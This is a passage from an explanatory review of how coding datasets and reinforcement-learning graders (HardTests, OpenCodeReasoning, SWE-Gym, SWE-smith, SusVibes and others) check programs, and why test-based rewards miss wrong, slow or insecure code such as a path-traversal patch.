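| Human competitors | 81.5 / 80.8 | 77.9 / 86.3 | 79.1 / 93.0 |

HardTests improves most on TACO's precision when judging the smaller model's programs. On the hardest problems, 17.8 per cent of that model's programs that passed the TACO tests were correct, compared with 55.9 per cent of those that passed HardTests. Removing the targeted inputs lowers average precision on this model's programs from 79.2 to 64.7 per cent, and keeping only the ten directly written inputs lowers it to 42.4 per cent.

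On human submissions, HardTests has slightly lower precision than TACO. The HardTests paper suggests that less skilled programmers, including small models, write more programs that work but are too slow, and that large inputs catch these. Of the models' wrong programs, 30.0 per cent were too slow, compared with 14.9 per cent of the humans'.

There is little evidence on how the choice of tests affects training. He et al. trained Qwen3-4B twice on about 5,000 problems, changing only the tests, and evaluated the results on 105 LiveCodeBench problems. The untrained model solved 38.5 per cent. Training with TACO's tests lowered this to 37.0 per cent, and HardTests raised it to 39.4, but one percentage point is only about one problem. The advantage of HardTests was clearer when the model had ten attempts per problem, solving 64.8 per cent against 57.1 with TACO's tests.

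In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues build a similar pipeline for TACO. A model turns the problem's rules into a validator and writes a generator for ordinary, extreme and complex inputs, and a reference solution supplies the outputs. Ye and colleagues also ask models of different sizes to write wrong programs, imitating programmers of different skill. To save computation, they keep only the tests that catch these programs, plus the longest and shortest inputs.

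With DeepSeek-R1 as the model, the full set detected 95.6 per cent of such wrong programs and a reduced set of about 20 tests detected 94.7 per cent, compared with 89.3 per cent for TACO's original tests. This measure corresponds to the true negative rate, so a set of tests that rejected every program would score 100 per cent. Replacing TACO's tests with the reduced set during training raised the LiveCodeBench scores of four Qwen models by 0.6 to 1.4 points.

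Ye and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 10,000 random KodCode problems. Rewards quickly approached 1, so programs in the same group rarely received different rewards and the model barely changed. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 15.9 to 16.4 per cent. Ye and colleagues blame false positives, but easy problems would have the same effect, and the DeepCoder team had rejected KodCode as too easy. Results on a filtered set help to separate the two explanations. After they removed easy problems and those with few tests, the model scored 17.5 per cent when trained with KodCode's own tests and 19.4 per cent with Ye and colleagues' tests.

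### Nearly correct programs and partial credit

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping*, start from actual wrong programs instead of descriptions of them. Their method is called RobustTests:

1. A model writes many programs for a problem, and the pipeline keeps those that pass some of the existing tests but not all.
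2. The model reads batches of these nearly correct programs and writes inputs that should break at least one of them.
3. A validator removes invalid inputs, and a reference solution supplies the outputs.
4. The pipeline discards tests that break none of the programs, groups the rest by which programs they break, and picks tests from each group.

The last step avoids a set of 40 tests that all catch the same mistake.

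Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on about 3,300 problems from CodeContests+, with about 40 tests for each. The model scored 68.39 per cent on LiveCodeBench, compared with 65.41 per cent when trained with the original CodeContests+ tests. Most of the gain came from better tests, which gave 67.84 per cent with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward. Tests made by the HardTests method gave 65.25 per cent, and tests that a model wrote directly gave 65.75 per cent. Generators and validators therefore brought no visible benefit in this comparison, despite their better measured accuracy.

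The remaining half a point came from partial credit. A program that passes every test earns 1.1, one that passes none earns −0.1, and any other program earns a tenth of its share of passed tests. This avoids the earlier problem with scoring the five Backspace programs by their share of passed tests. The slow program and the one that checks only the ending now earn 0.07 each, below the group's average of 0.21. Their adjustments are −0.31, so training discourages them, though less than the two programs that fail every test, which get −0.68. The correct program gets +1.97.

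Partial credit is useful mainly because some tests are still wrong. A correct program that fails one invalid test gets no credit if it must pass every test, but with partial credit it still scores above most wrong programs. Partial credit added half a point when Zhang and colleagues used the validator and 1.2 points when they left it out.

The validator rejected about 30 per cent of the generated tests, and a manual inspection found that about 10 per cent of the accepted ones were invalid. If these were spread randomly, only about 1.5 per cent of problems with 40 tests would have no invalid tests, and strict grading would hardly ever reward a correct program. Since strict grading worked reasonably well, the invalid tests must be concentrated in some problems, or correct programs must often pass them anyway.

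### Removing problems instead of adding tests

A trainer can also discard problems with doubtful tests. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) discards such problems from TACO to get reliable tests for training a model to write tests.

| Step | Problems left |
|---|---|
| TACO's training problems | 25,433 |
| Keep those with at least 50 tests | 10,605 |
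| Keep those with at least one submitted solution | 7,918 |
| Keep those where a submitted solution passes every test | 6,318 |

The first step removes more than half of the problems, although TACO averages over 50 tests per problem. A few problems with hundreds of tests raise that average, but about 4,000 problems in the TACO data that Ye and colleagues used had five tests or fewer.

The last step is more worrying, because a fifth of the 7,918 problems with plenty of tests and at least one solution had no solution that passed every test. TACO doesn't guarantee that its solutions are correct, so some may be wrong. Another cause, according to Xu and colleagues, is that stored tests can't verify some kinds of problems. As with the DeepCoder data, the true positive and true negative rates for the problems that pass this step are still unknown.

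### What better tests measure

All these methods make the reward a more accurate measure of functional correctness. They catch more wrong and slow programs and reject fewer correct ones, but they still check only the properties that the old tests were meant to check.

For security, validating test inputs makes the tests less useful. The `int` and `eval` versions of the Backspace program behave differently only if the first line is not a plain number. Mutation could in principle produce such a line, although the 30 solutions would be unlikely to agree on an output. A validator rejects the line, so a better validator makes it more certain that both programs receive the same reward.

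## What OpenCodeReasoning checks before it keeps a solution

OpenCodeReasoning, NVIDIA's large open corpus of programming contest solutions, keeps programs that fail their tests or don't start. It is meant for distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the solutions, so the only checks are the ones NVIDIA applied before releasing the data.

### Four checks on format

Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, collected 28,904 questions from TACO, APPS, CodeContests and a separate set of Codeforces problems. They had DeepSeek-R1 write many answers to each question, including its reasoning, and kept an answer if it met four conditions:

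- the reasoning stands between the tags that mark it as reasoning;
- a marked block of code follows the reasoning;
- the reasoning itself contains no block of code;
- the code parses, meaning that a tool called Tree-sitter can read it as grammatical Python or C++.

OpenCodeReasoning bans code inside the reasoning to make the final program easier to find when someone evaluates a model trained on the data, not to check quality.

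These checks removed very few answers. The released corpus has 736,712 Python samples, about 25 per question, and there are another 355,792 in C++. Codeforces supplied 36 per cent of the questions but more than half of the Python samples.

Parsing catches a missing bracket or a badly indented line, but it doesn't show that the program starts, finishes or prints anything. For example, a program that imports a nonexistent library still parses. All five of the earlier Backspace programs would pass, including the slow one and the one that checks only the ending, and so would the version that calls `eval` on its input.

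### The experiment behind the decision

Ahmad and colleagues did run some of the programs to find out whether they should discard the failures. They ran the 445,618 samples whose questions came from CodeContests on up to 50 tests per question, and about a third passed. They then trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct separately on all of these samples, on the ones that passed, and on an equal number that failed. The scores are percentages of problems solved.

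| Training data | Samples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 445,618 | 54.1 | 16.59 |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0 | 15.34 |
| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3 | 15.53 |

Filtering lowered the LiveCodeBench score by 7.1 points, so Ahmad and colleagues concluded that a variety of questions mattered more than correct solutions. But the unfiltered set is also three times as large as the filtered one, and they found elsewhere that more data raises scores. The two smaller sets make a fairer comparison. Training on the solutions that failed gave a score 5.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench than training on those that passed, but only 0.2 points higher on CodeContests.

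Ahmad and colleagues found that the failed solutions tend to belong to harder questions, which is a more likely explanation than wrong programs being better teaching material than right ones. DeepSeek-R1 solves 98.5 per cent of the easy problems on LiveCodeBench but only 37.4 per cent of the hard ones, so keeping only its successes leaves mostly easy questions.

Suppose a model writes 20 answers to an easy question and 20 to a hard one. If 19 answers to the easy question and 2 to the hard one pass, the failing set has 1 answer to the easy question and 18 to the hard one. Training on the failing set therefore gives a model far more examples from hard problems than training on the passing set.

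Faulty tests may have made this worse. Some CodeContests questions have tests that reject almost every answer, however good, so a filter that relies on those tests leaves these questions with almost no answers.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that correctness is unimportant. Testing that would require training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions to the same questions. The experiment also doesn't show that filtering has to lower scores, because a trainer could ask for more attempts at the hard questions until some pass.

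A failed answer may still be useful, because much of each sample is reasoning, and an answer can follow a sound approach for pages before one line of code makes it fail. Ahmad and colleagues compared how often six habits, such as backtracking, appear in right and wrong answers to the same problem. Only two, checking one's own work and splitting the problem into smaller goals, differed significantly. Each was more frequent in the right answers for 58 per cent of problems.

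The missing filter probably makes little difference for security, because a test-based filter would also have kept the `eval` version of the Backspace program.

### Pass rates and verdicts in the second version

*OPENCODEREASONING-II* (Ahmad, Majumdar et al., 2025) expanded the corpus to 34,125 questions, with 1.4 million Python and 1.17 million C++ solutions. DeepSeek-R1 again wrote the solutions, and the checks for keeping them still covered format and parsing, but each solution now comes with information about whether it works.

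One new field gives a verdict of "right" or "wrong". The model QwQ-32B read each question and solution and wrote a critique that ended with this verdict. Ahmad and colleagues had also tried a scale from 1 to 5 and a "partially correct" option, but the models they tested mostly gave answers at the extremes.

The other field is a pass rate, the share of tests that the program passed. It covers about 60 per cent of the corpus, because Ahmad and colleagues ran only solutions to questions with at least five tests. If a question had more than 50, they picked 50 at random. If only one of a question's 200 tests exposes a mistake, that sample will miss it three-quarters of the time.

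OpenCodeReasoning does not filter solutions by pass rate or verdict. A solution with a pass rate of zero and the verdict "wrong" stays in the corpus, so a user who wants only working programs has to remove it.

### Turning the fields into a reward

Ahmad and colleagues suggest using the pass rates for offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from stored programs and their scores instead of writing new programs during training. There are about 41 Python solutions per question, enough to treat them like a rollout group. A user could proceed as follows:

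1. Collect the stored solutions to one question.
2. Give each a reward, such as 1 if its pass rate is 1.0 and 0 otherwise.
3. Drop the question if all rewards are the same.
4. Compute each solution's adjustment from the group's average and standard deviation, as before.

Where there is no pass rate, the verdict could serve as the reward. Suppose the corpus contains four solutions to Backspace, and the tests compare the printed text exactly:

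| Stored program | Pass rate | Verdict | Reward from pass rate | Reward from verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the number with `int` | 1.0 | right | 1 | 1 |
| Reads the number with `eval` | 1.0 | right | 1 | 1 |
| Prints `yes` | 0 | right | 0 | 1 |
| Checks only the ending | 0.7 | wrong | 0 | 0 |

The pass-rate reward measures agreement with the stored tests, including any faulty ones, while the reward from the verdict depends on whether QwQ-32B labels the program as correct. Using the verdict can correct some false negatives, because a model that reads the problem statement can detect that `yes` is allowed, but it can also introduce errors that no test would make.

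The number of errors is hard to estimate. Ahmad and colleagues had several models each judge ten of their own solutions to every LiveCodeBench problem, and counted a problem as a success only if all ten verdicts were correct. QwQ-32B succeeded on 67.2 per cent of the easy Python problems, 39.3 per cent of the medium ones and 9.8 per cent of the hard ones, or 33 per cent overall. If its mistakes were independent, about nine in ten of its individual verdicts would be correct. But they probably aren't independent, and in the corpus QwQ-32B judges another model's programs, so that estimate may not apply there. Still, its verdicts seem least reliable on hard problems, where a correct program is most valuable.

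The `int` and `eval` programs get the same score with either reward. When the reward uses the pass rates, both get an adjustment of +1, so training makes both more likely. To separate them, a user would have to add a field that the corpus doesn't have, for example by running a static analyser, which looks for risky patterns in code without executing it.

Another limitation of offline training is that the stored programs contain DeepSeek-R1's mistakes, which may differ from those of the model being trained. The alternative is to keep only the questions, fetch their tests from the original datasets and grade the model's own programs. DeepSeek-R1's pass rates are then useful mainly for choosing questions, since a question it always solves may be too easy.

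### How NVIDIA's later releases changed the checks

NVIDIA itself took the second route when training the small open model described in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). It turned OpenCodeReasoning's questions into 22,000 reinforcement-learning tasks with at most 50 tests each. It also removed tasks that the model already solved every time.

Two later papers train on NVIDIA's contest problems and give a reward of 1 only if a program passes all the tests. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the training mix from that model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a training recipe for an open model, uses 9,393 of the problems with a stdin/stdout judge. If a problem has more than 50 tests, the judge selects the same 50 for every program, so no program in a rollout group gets an easier set than the others.

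The data for imitation changed more slowly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* pairs OpenCodeReasoning's questions with answers from a newer version of DeepSeek-R1. Its filters remove malformed samples, repetitive reasoning and certain nationalistic phrases, but the report doesn't mention testing the contest programs. NVIDIA did test another part of the same data, keeping generated code for graphics processors only if it compiled and gave the same numbers as a reference program. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes another family of NVIDIA models, limits the length of contest answers and removes overlaps with benchmarks, but it doesn't mention running the programs either.

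In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed the original decision. They gathered about 165,000 coding questions from OpenCodeReasoning, HardTests and another corpus, and had GPT-OSS-120B answer them. If a question had usable tests, they kept only answers whose code was correct. If it had none, they generally kept the longer answers, assuming that more reasoning means a more thorough analysis.

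That assumption is doubtful. OpenCodeReasoning-II cites evidence that longer reasoning often goes with wrong solutions, and it picks the program with the shortest critique when a model labels several "right". Selecting for longer reasoning could therefore favour wrong programs on the questions where no test can catch them.

NVIDIA came to use fewer reinforcement-learning tasks and to select them more strictly. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a set of contest problems with "strong test cases", of which about 3,500 remained after NVIDIA removed every problem that the model solved in all eight attempts. Users also filter the open releases. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, started from the 34,000 problems in Nemotron-Competitive-Programming-v1 and kept the 26,600 that they could judge reliably on their own machines.

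The most careful check of the graders is in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026). They built a separate environment for each of 22,000 problems and required that known correct solutions receive the expected score and known wrong ones fail. Requiring wrong solutions to fail goes further than the DeepCoder team's check. They also had GPT-OSS-120B write more solutions to expose faults, such as missing files, that the known solutions might not reveal. About 4,000 problems had tests reliable enough for reinforcement learning, and 3,219 were left after they removed those that took more than five minutes to grade. They can't release the full corpus because they don't have the right to redistribute every problem.

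Ficek and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 1.2 million answers to these problems for models to imitate. They describe no step that discards answers whose programs fail, so the change in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* has not become standard practice at NVIDIA.

Their smaller model also learned most from imitation. Its score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder contest benchmark, rose from 17.6 to 70.7 per cent through imitation, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.6. Ficek and colleagues think the second gain was small partly because the model was already strong and partly because a single pass-or-fail reward gives little information about an answer that can run to 255,000 tokens (words or parts of words).

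None of the filters that these reports describe for contest solutions checks for security flaws. A model can therefore learn unsafe habits such as `eval(input())` by imitating those solutions, and a security reward applied later in training would have to undo them.

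## What repository environments check

A repository environment gives the model a real software project instead of a contest problem. A repository holds a project's files and their change history. On the hosting site GitHub, users open issues to report bugs and request features. A developer can respond with a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers merge it if they approve. Many pull requests also add tests for the behaviour they change, and those tests can later serve as a grader.

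### From a merged pull request to a task

Most corpora of this kind follow SWE-bench, a benchmark with 2,294 issues from 12 Python projects. Its method turns a merged pull request into a task in seven steps.

1. Find a merged pull request that resolves an issue and changes at least one test.
2. Separate the changes to the tests from the rest, which becomes the reference fix.
3. Restore the repository to its state before the merge.
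4. Build a container with the software that this old version needs.
5. Add the new tests, run the test suite without the reference fix and then with it, and record which results change.
6. Give the model the issue text and the old code, but not the new tests. The model works as an agent, reading files, running commands and editing code over many turns until it submits a patch, which is its set of changes.
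7. Apply the patch, add the new tests and run the chosen ones.

Step 5 sorts the tests into fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass. Fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference fix, so they check whether a patch resolves the issue. Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the fix, so they check whether a patch breaks something that worked before. *SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual scoring rule, in which the reward is 1 if all the required tests pass and 0 otherwise.

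Building and storing containers takes a lot of resources, so Sun and colleagues replace the test run with a second model that predicts the test report from the patch and the tests. The predicted reward covers the same tests as a real run but adds the second model's errors.

### A patch that passes every test

Suppose a web application lets visitors read reports from the folder `/srv/reports`:

```python
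from pathlib import Path

REPORTS = Path("/srv/reports")

def read_report(name):
    return (REPORTS / Path(name).name).read_text()
```

The expression `Path(name).name` keeps only the last part of a path. A request for `2026/may.txt` therefore looks for `may.txt` in the main folder and fails. A user opens an issue saying that the application can't find reports in subfolders. A model might solve this by using the whole name:

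```python
def read_report(name):
    return (REPORTS / name).read_text()
```

A more careful patch also checks where the path leads:

```python
def read_report(name):
    path = (REPORTS / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(REPORTS):
        raise FileNotFoundError(name)
    return path.read_text()
```

The task has three tests. The last row of the table shows a request that nobody tested.

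| Request and correct result | Kind of test | Old code | Short patch | Careful patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `summary.txt` returns the report | pass-to-pass | right | right | right |
| `missing.txt` gives an error | pass-to-pass | right | right | right |
| `2026/may.txt` returns the report | fail-to-pass | wrong | right | right |
| `../passwords.txt` gives an error | none | right | wrong | right |

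Both patches earn a reward of 1, so training doesn't favour the careful one. In a file path, `..` stands for the parent folder, so the short patch sends `/srv/passwords.txt` to anyone who asks for it. The Common Weakness Enumeration lists this flaw as path traversal (CWE-22). The old code avoided it by accident, because it ignored all folder names.

One more test, requesting `../passwords.txt`, would have distinguished the two patches. The old code already rejects this request, so the test would be a pass-to-pass test, and the short patch would fail it.

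A comparable mistake in a contest program such as Backspace would expose nothing. Here, a stranger chooses the file name and the server holds files the stranger shouldn't see, so the function has an attack surface. An attack surface is the set of points where someone untrusted can reach a program and gain something they shouldn't.

### SWE-Gym

In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the first public training environment that combines real GitHub issues with working containers and tests. They selected 358 Python projects with more than 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity), more than 500 pull requests and more than 100 contributors. They used SWE-bench's script to extract 64,689 tasks from these projects, each with an issue, the old code and the developers' fix.

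This larger set, SWE-Gym Raw, has no working environments, and its tests may not detect the bugs. A model can learn to imitate the fixes, but a trainer can't compute a test-based reward without first building the environments.

Pan and colleagues built environments for 11 of the projects, which took about 200 hours of human work and 10,000 hours of processor time. They kept a task only if the code passed more tests with the reference fix than without it, so every task has at least one fail-to-pass test. This left 2,438 tasks, nearly a third of them from pandas, a library for working with tables of data.

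The average task has a 240-word issue, a project with about 341,000 lines of non-test code, and a reference fix that changes 70 lines. It also has 761 tests, of which 10 are fail-to-pass tests, which fail before the fix and pass after it. The rest mostly check that existing behaviour still works, so any security check in the reward is more likely to come from the project's older tests than from the tests for the issue.

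Pan and colleagues used SWE-Gym for imitation rather than reinforcement learning. They collected 491 successful attempts by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on them. The model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked tasks, rose from 7.0 to 20.6 per cent.

### Where newer corpora get their bugs and tests

SWE-Gym depends on people for the bug, the fix, the tests, the issue text and much of the setup. Later projects automate some of these.

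In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) start from commits, which are individual recorded changes, so they don't need an issue or a pull request. They use a commit's own tests where it has any and generate fail-to-pass tests where it doesn't. A language model then writes the issue text from the code change, the failing tests and their output. Text written this way is unlikely to mention a requirement that the tests leave out, but it seems to work well for training. On SWE-bench Verified, models trained on 400 successful attempts scored 28.0 per cent when the training tasks used real issues and 27.8 per cent when they used synthetic ones.

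Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, reverse the process. They set up a healthy project once and then insert bugs into it:

- a language model changes a function to make it wrong (17,887 tasks);
- a program alters the code's structure, for example by deleting a condition (15,641);
- several such bugs appear together (10,092);
- a language model rewrites a function from its header and description, often imperfectly (4,173);
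- a language model undoes an old pull request (2,344).

The dataset includes a bug only if it breaks at least one existing test, and the tests it breaks become the task's fail-to-pass tests. Tasks from the same project share a container, so all 50,137 tasks need only 295 gigabytes. SWE-Gym needs 6 terabytes for a twentieth as many tasks, according to a comparison in *SWE-MiniSandbox* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

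SWE-smith keeps a bug only if it breaks a test, so it can teach a model to restore a missing security check only where the maintainers had already tested for it. Suppose a project contains the careful version of `read_report`, and SWE-smith deletes the condition that checks the path. If a test requests a file outside the folder, the deletion becomes a task in which a patch must restore the protection. Otherwise, no test fails, and SWE-smith discards the bug.

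Two projects make injected bugs more realistic but still depend on tests. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) trains a model on reversed bug fixes, which turn correct code into faulty code, so that it can create bugs elsewhere. In *SWE-Hub* (2026), an agent looks for code that the test suite runs and other parts of the program depend on, then introduces a subtle fault there. The pipeline confirms the bug when tests that used to pass now fail.

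*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) also uses real pull requests, but on a much larger scale. It began with 29.5 million and used an agent to work out how to install and test each project.

| Stage | Pull requests left |
|---|---|
| All | 29,511,758 |
| With tests | 8,593,722 |
| Also linked to an issue | 805,598 |
| From suitable repositories | 583,809 |
| Working environment and a fail-to-pass test | 41,349 |
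| Clear issue text | 33,049 |
| Same test results in three runs | 32,079 |

More than two-thirds of the pull requests came without tests, leaving a grader nothing to run. Badertdinov and colleagues also released over 120,000 tasks that don't need a linked issue, with descriptions written by a model.

The next table compares the main sources.

| Corpus | Tasks | Origin of the bug | Origin of the tests | Issue text |
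|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | Real code before a pull request | Developers | Human |
| R2E-Gym | 8,135 | Real code before a commit | Developers, or generated | Model |
| SWE-smith | 50,137 | Inserted into working code | Existing tests that the bug breaks | Model |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | Real code before a pull request | Developers | Human |

Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, a July 2026 announcement, puts about 198,000 software tasks from these and newer corpora behind a common interface. SWE-smith has grown to 88,130 tasks in eight languages. Among the newer corpora, OpenSWE has 45,320 tasks, each with its own grading script, and Scale-SWE has 20,181 Python tasks. SWE-Lego has 4,432 tasks from real projects in the style of SWE-bench, and Multi-SWE has 4,703 in languages such as Java, Go and Rust.

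### Two ways to train on the tasks

Prime Intellect used repository tasks for reinforcement learning when it trained INTELLECT-3, a model with 106 billion parameters. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes three harnesses, programs that run the agent and the tests. The harnesses match the formats of R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and Multi-SWE, because each corpus stores its containers and tests differently.

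The agent receives a repository and an issue, and can run commands and edit files for up to 200 turns. When it submits a patch, the harness runs the project's test suite and checks whether the right tests have changed from failing to passing. If the sandbox breaks down, Senghaas and colleagues leave the attempt out of training instead of counting it as a failure. The harnesses let the trainer use the corpora interchangeably, but the meaning of a reward of 1 depends on who or what wrote the tests.

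Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) uses the same kinds of tasks to train a model by imitation. Qwen3-Coder-480B made 258,134 attempts at 51,201 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-rebench, the Python predecessor of SWE-rebench V2. Together AI then trained Qwen3-32B on only the 155,144 attempts whose patches passed the tests, whereas OpenCodeReasoning also kept failed attempts. The trained model solved 59.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified.

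Filtering by tests would keep both patches for `read_report`. The instructions for Qwen3-Coder may even favour the short one, because they specify the minimal changes that satisfy the issue, and the path check adds three lines that the issue doesn't call for.

### What a validated task guarantees

Repository tasks break easily, for instance when a test needs a website that has since changed. Prime Intellect therefore requires each task to give full reward for the reference fix but not for unchanged code. It repeats failed runs of the reference fix up to ten times to tell unreliable tests from broken ones.

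| Corpus | Tasks before validation | Tasks after |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym (training subset) | 4,578 | 4,522 |
| SWE-Lego | 4,432 | 4,323 |
| Scale-SWE | 20,181 | 17,202 |
| Multi-SWE | 4,703 | 2,232 |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 32,079 | 6,275 |

SWE-rebench V2 lost the most, although its tasks had already given the same results in three runs. Part of the loss came from Prime Intellect removing whole languages because their containers didn't work.

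The rule tests only the reference fix and the unchanged code, so other correct patches may fail. Prime Intellect notes that tests from pull requests often require a particular error message or internal function name, which the issue may not mention. Badertdinov and colleagues had a model flag tasks with such problems, then compared 60 flagged and unflagged tasks matched for language and size. With three attempts per task, five models solved 26 to 34 per cent of the unflagged tasks but only 4 to 8 per cent of the flagged ones. Many of the failures on flagged tasks may be correct patches that the tests rejected, though some of these tasks, such as those with vague issues, may be harder.

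Wrong patches may also pass, because the rule checks the tests against only one wrong program, the old code. Ficek and colleagues were stricter with their contest problems and required known wrong solutions to fail.

An insecure reference fix also satisfies the rule. If the maintainers had merged the short patch for `read_report`, the old code would fail the test for `2026/may.txt`, the reference fix would pass all three tests, and the task would count as valid.

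Validation can also remove tasks in which security matters. Most of the 56 tasks that Prime Intellect dropped from R2E-Gym come from aiohttp and tornado, two libraries for building web servers, and have tests that depend on the network or timing. SWE-rebench V2 leaves out projects that need several services or an external database, because each task must run in a single container. These choices make rewards more reliable, but they tend to exclude software that receives data from untrusted sources.

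### When a test contains an attack

A repository reward depends on security when the tests include an attack, most clearly when the task comes from a pull request that fixes a vulnerability. Suppose a project uses the short version of `read_report`, and someone reports that it reveals `passwords.txt`. The maintainers merge the careful version with a test that requests `../passwords.txt` and checks for an error. In the resulting task this is a fail-to-pass test, so a patch must block the request to earn a reward.

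Even then, the reward covers only the attacks the maintainers thought of. A patch that rejects every name containing `..` would pass this test, but a request for `/etc/passwd` would still return the server's list of user accounts, because Python's `/` operator for paths discards the folder on its left when the name on its right starts with a slash.

In SWE-rebench V2, a model assigned each task one or more of 12 categories, including `security_bug`, so a trainer can select or count the tasks with that label. The label describes the whole pull request and doesn't guarantee that a test contains an attack. Badertdinov and colleagues plan to add measures such as speed and memory use to the reward, but they don't list security.

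Vulnerability fixes with usable tests seem to be scarce. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, began with over 20,000 vulnerability fixes from ten years of open-source development and ended up with 186 tasks. Among other filters, they accepted only projects in fairly recent versions of Python and dropped every fix that changed no tests. These numbers suggest that a trainer can't expect to find many ready-made security tasks, but because of the filters, they don't give the share of such tasks in an ordinary corpus.

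### Security tests on working patches

Zhao and colleagues built SusVibes from 186 tasks to measure how often patches that pass functional tests are insecure. Each task comes from a feature that a developer wrote with a vulnerability and later repaired. One agent removed the vulnerable feature from the code, and another wrote a request for it that doesn't mention security. The functional tests date from before the repair, and the security tests come from the repair.

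Zhao and colleagues then ran three versions of each project. The version without the feature had to fail both sets of tests, the vulnerable version had to pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the repaired version had to pass both. People also reviewed the security tests and rewrote those that would reject a secure program just because it worked differently from the original. The average task has 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

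They tested four models in three agent frameworks, which are programs that let a model use tools. The results below are percentages for the SWE-agent framework.

| Model | Passed functional tests | Passed both sets | Working patches that were insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0 | 11.8 | 79 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1 | 12.9 | 65 |
| Kimi K2 | 21.5 | 5.4 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3 | 6.5 | 64 |

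A reward based on the functional tests would have reinforced every working patch, including the insecure ones. Gemini 3 Pro solved twice as many tasks as its predecessor, but about the same share of its working patches was insecure.

In one task, Claude 4 Sonnet had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a framework for building websites. For accounts with no usable password, Django's repaired version runs a fake check so that the function takes about as long as usual, but the model's version returned immediately. An attacker could use the time difference to find out which usernames exist. Both versions return the same result, so a test that checks only the result can't distinguish them.

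Telling Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid helped only a little. When Zhao and colleagues did this, the share of tasks with a working and secure patch rose from 11.8 to 15.1 per cent, while the share with a working patch fell from 57.0 to 55.4 per cent.

These rates don't apply to repository tasks in general, because Zhao and colleagues chose only features that a developer had once implemented with a vulnerability that the functional tests missed. The models also date from 2025. But the tasks show that insecure reference fixes occur in practice. Developers had accepted every feature in its vulnerable form, so a corpus built from those changes could have stored the vulnerable code as the correct answer.

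Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025), in *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?*, studied ordinary tasks instead. They had Llama 3.3 write patches for about 21,000 SWE-bench issues and compared these with the developers' patches. They ran three static analysers on the files before and after each patch. A new warning counted only if at least two analysers flagged the same file and a manual check confirmed the flaw.

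Llama 3.3 introduced 135 flaws in 131 issues, and the developers introduced 12. The most common flaws were running system commands or Python code taken from untrusted input. For example, in the quantum computing project Qiskit, Llama 3.3 passed user input to `eval`, the same call that makes one version of the Backspace program unsafe.

Sajadi and colleagues also examined published patches by four agents for the 2,294 issues in the SWE-bench test set. OpenHands introduced 44 flaws in 11 issues, and the other three agents each introduced 2 to 4. The developers introduced 2 on the same issues.

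The flaws affected about 0.6 per cent of the issues for Llama 3.3 and 0.5 per cent for OpenHands, far below the rates in SusVibes. The choice of tasks and the method each explain part of the difference. Static analysers recognise dangerous calls such as `eval` much more easily than a missing precaution such as Django's fake password check, and requiring two of them to agree removes further cases. Sajadi and colleagues also counted flaws in all patches, whether or not they passed the tests, so the figures don't show how many insecure patches would have earned a reward.

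Their results also show why a label such as `security_bug` isn't enough to find the tasks where security matters. Of the 131 issues in which Llama 3.3 introduced a flaw, 101 were bug reports, none of them about security. Most described ordinary malfunctions or configuration problems, like the report about missing files in subfolders.

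## Why contest programs have almost no attack surface

The short patch for `read_report` lets anyone read a password file. A Backspace program can be written just as carelessly without harming anyone, because of where it runs, who sends it input and what it can access.

### Four conditions for an attack

A flaw matters for security only if an attack through it meets four conditions:

- There is an untrusted party, someone whose aims may conflict with those of the program's owner or users.
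- That party has a channel to the program, such as a web request or an uploaded file.
- The program can reach something worth protecting, such as private data, money or a service that other people rely on.
- The attack has an effect beyond the party's own rights, so that they can do something they couldn't do anyway.

The web version of `read_report` meets all four. If someone runs the same function on their own computer to open their own reports, requesting `../passwords.txt` gains them nothing, because they could already open that file in any text editor.

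### Methods, channels and data

Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing (2007), in *A Formal Model for A System’s Attack Surface*, give a definition that doesn't rely on an expert's knowledge of past attacks. Their model has a program, a user who plays the attacker, a store of data, and other systems that the program communicates with. The program's attack surface is a triple ⟨M, C, I⟩:

- M contains the methods through which data enters or leaves the program. A method that receives outside data from another method also counts.
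- C contains the channels by which others connect to the program, such as network sockets and pipes.
- I contains the untrusted data items, which persist between runs and which both the program and the attacker can use. Files, cookies and database records are examples.

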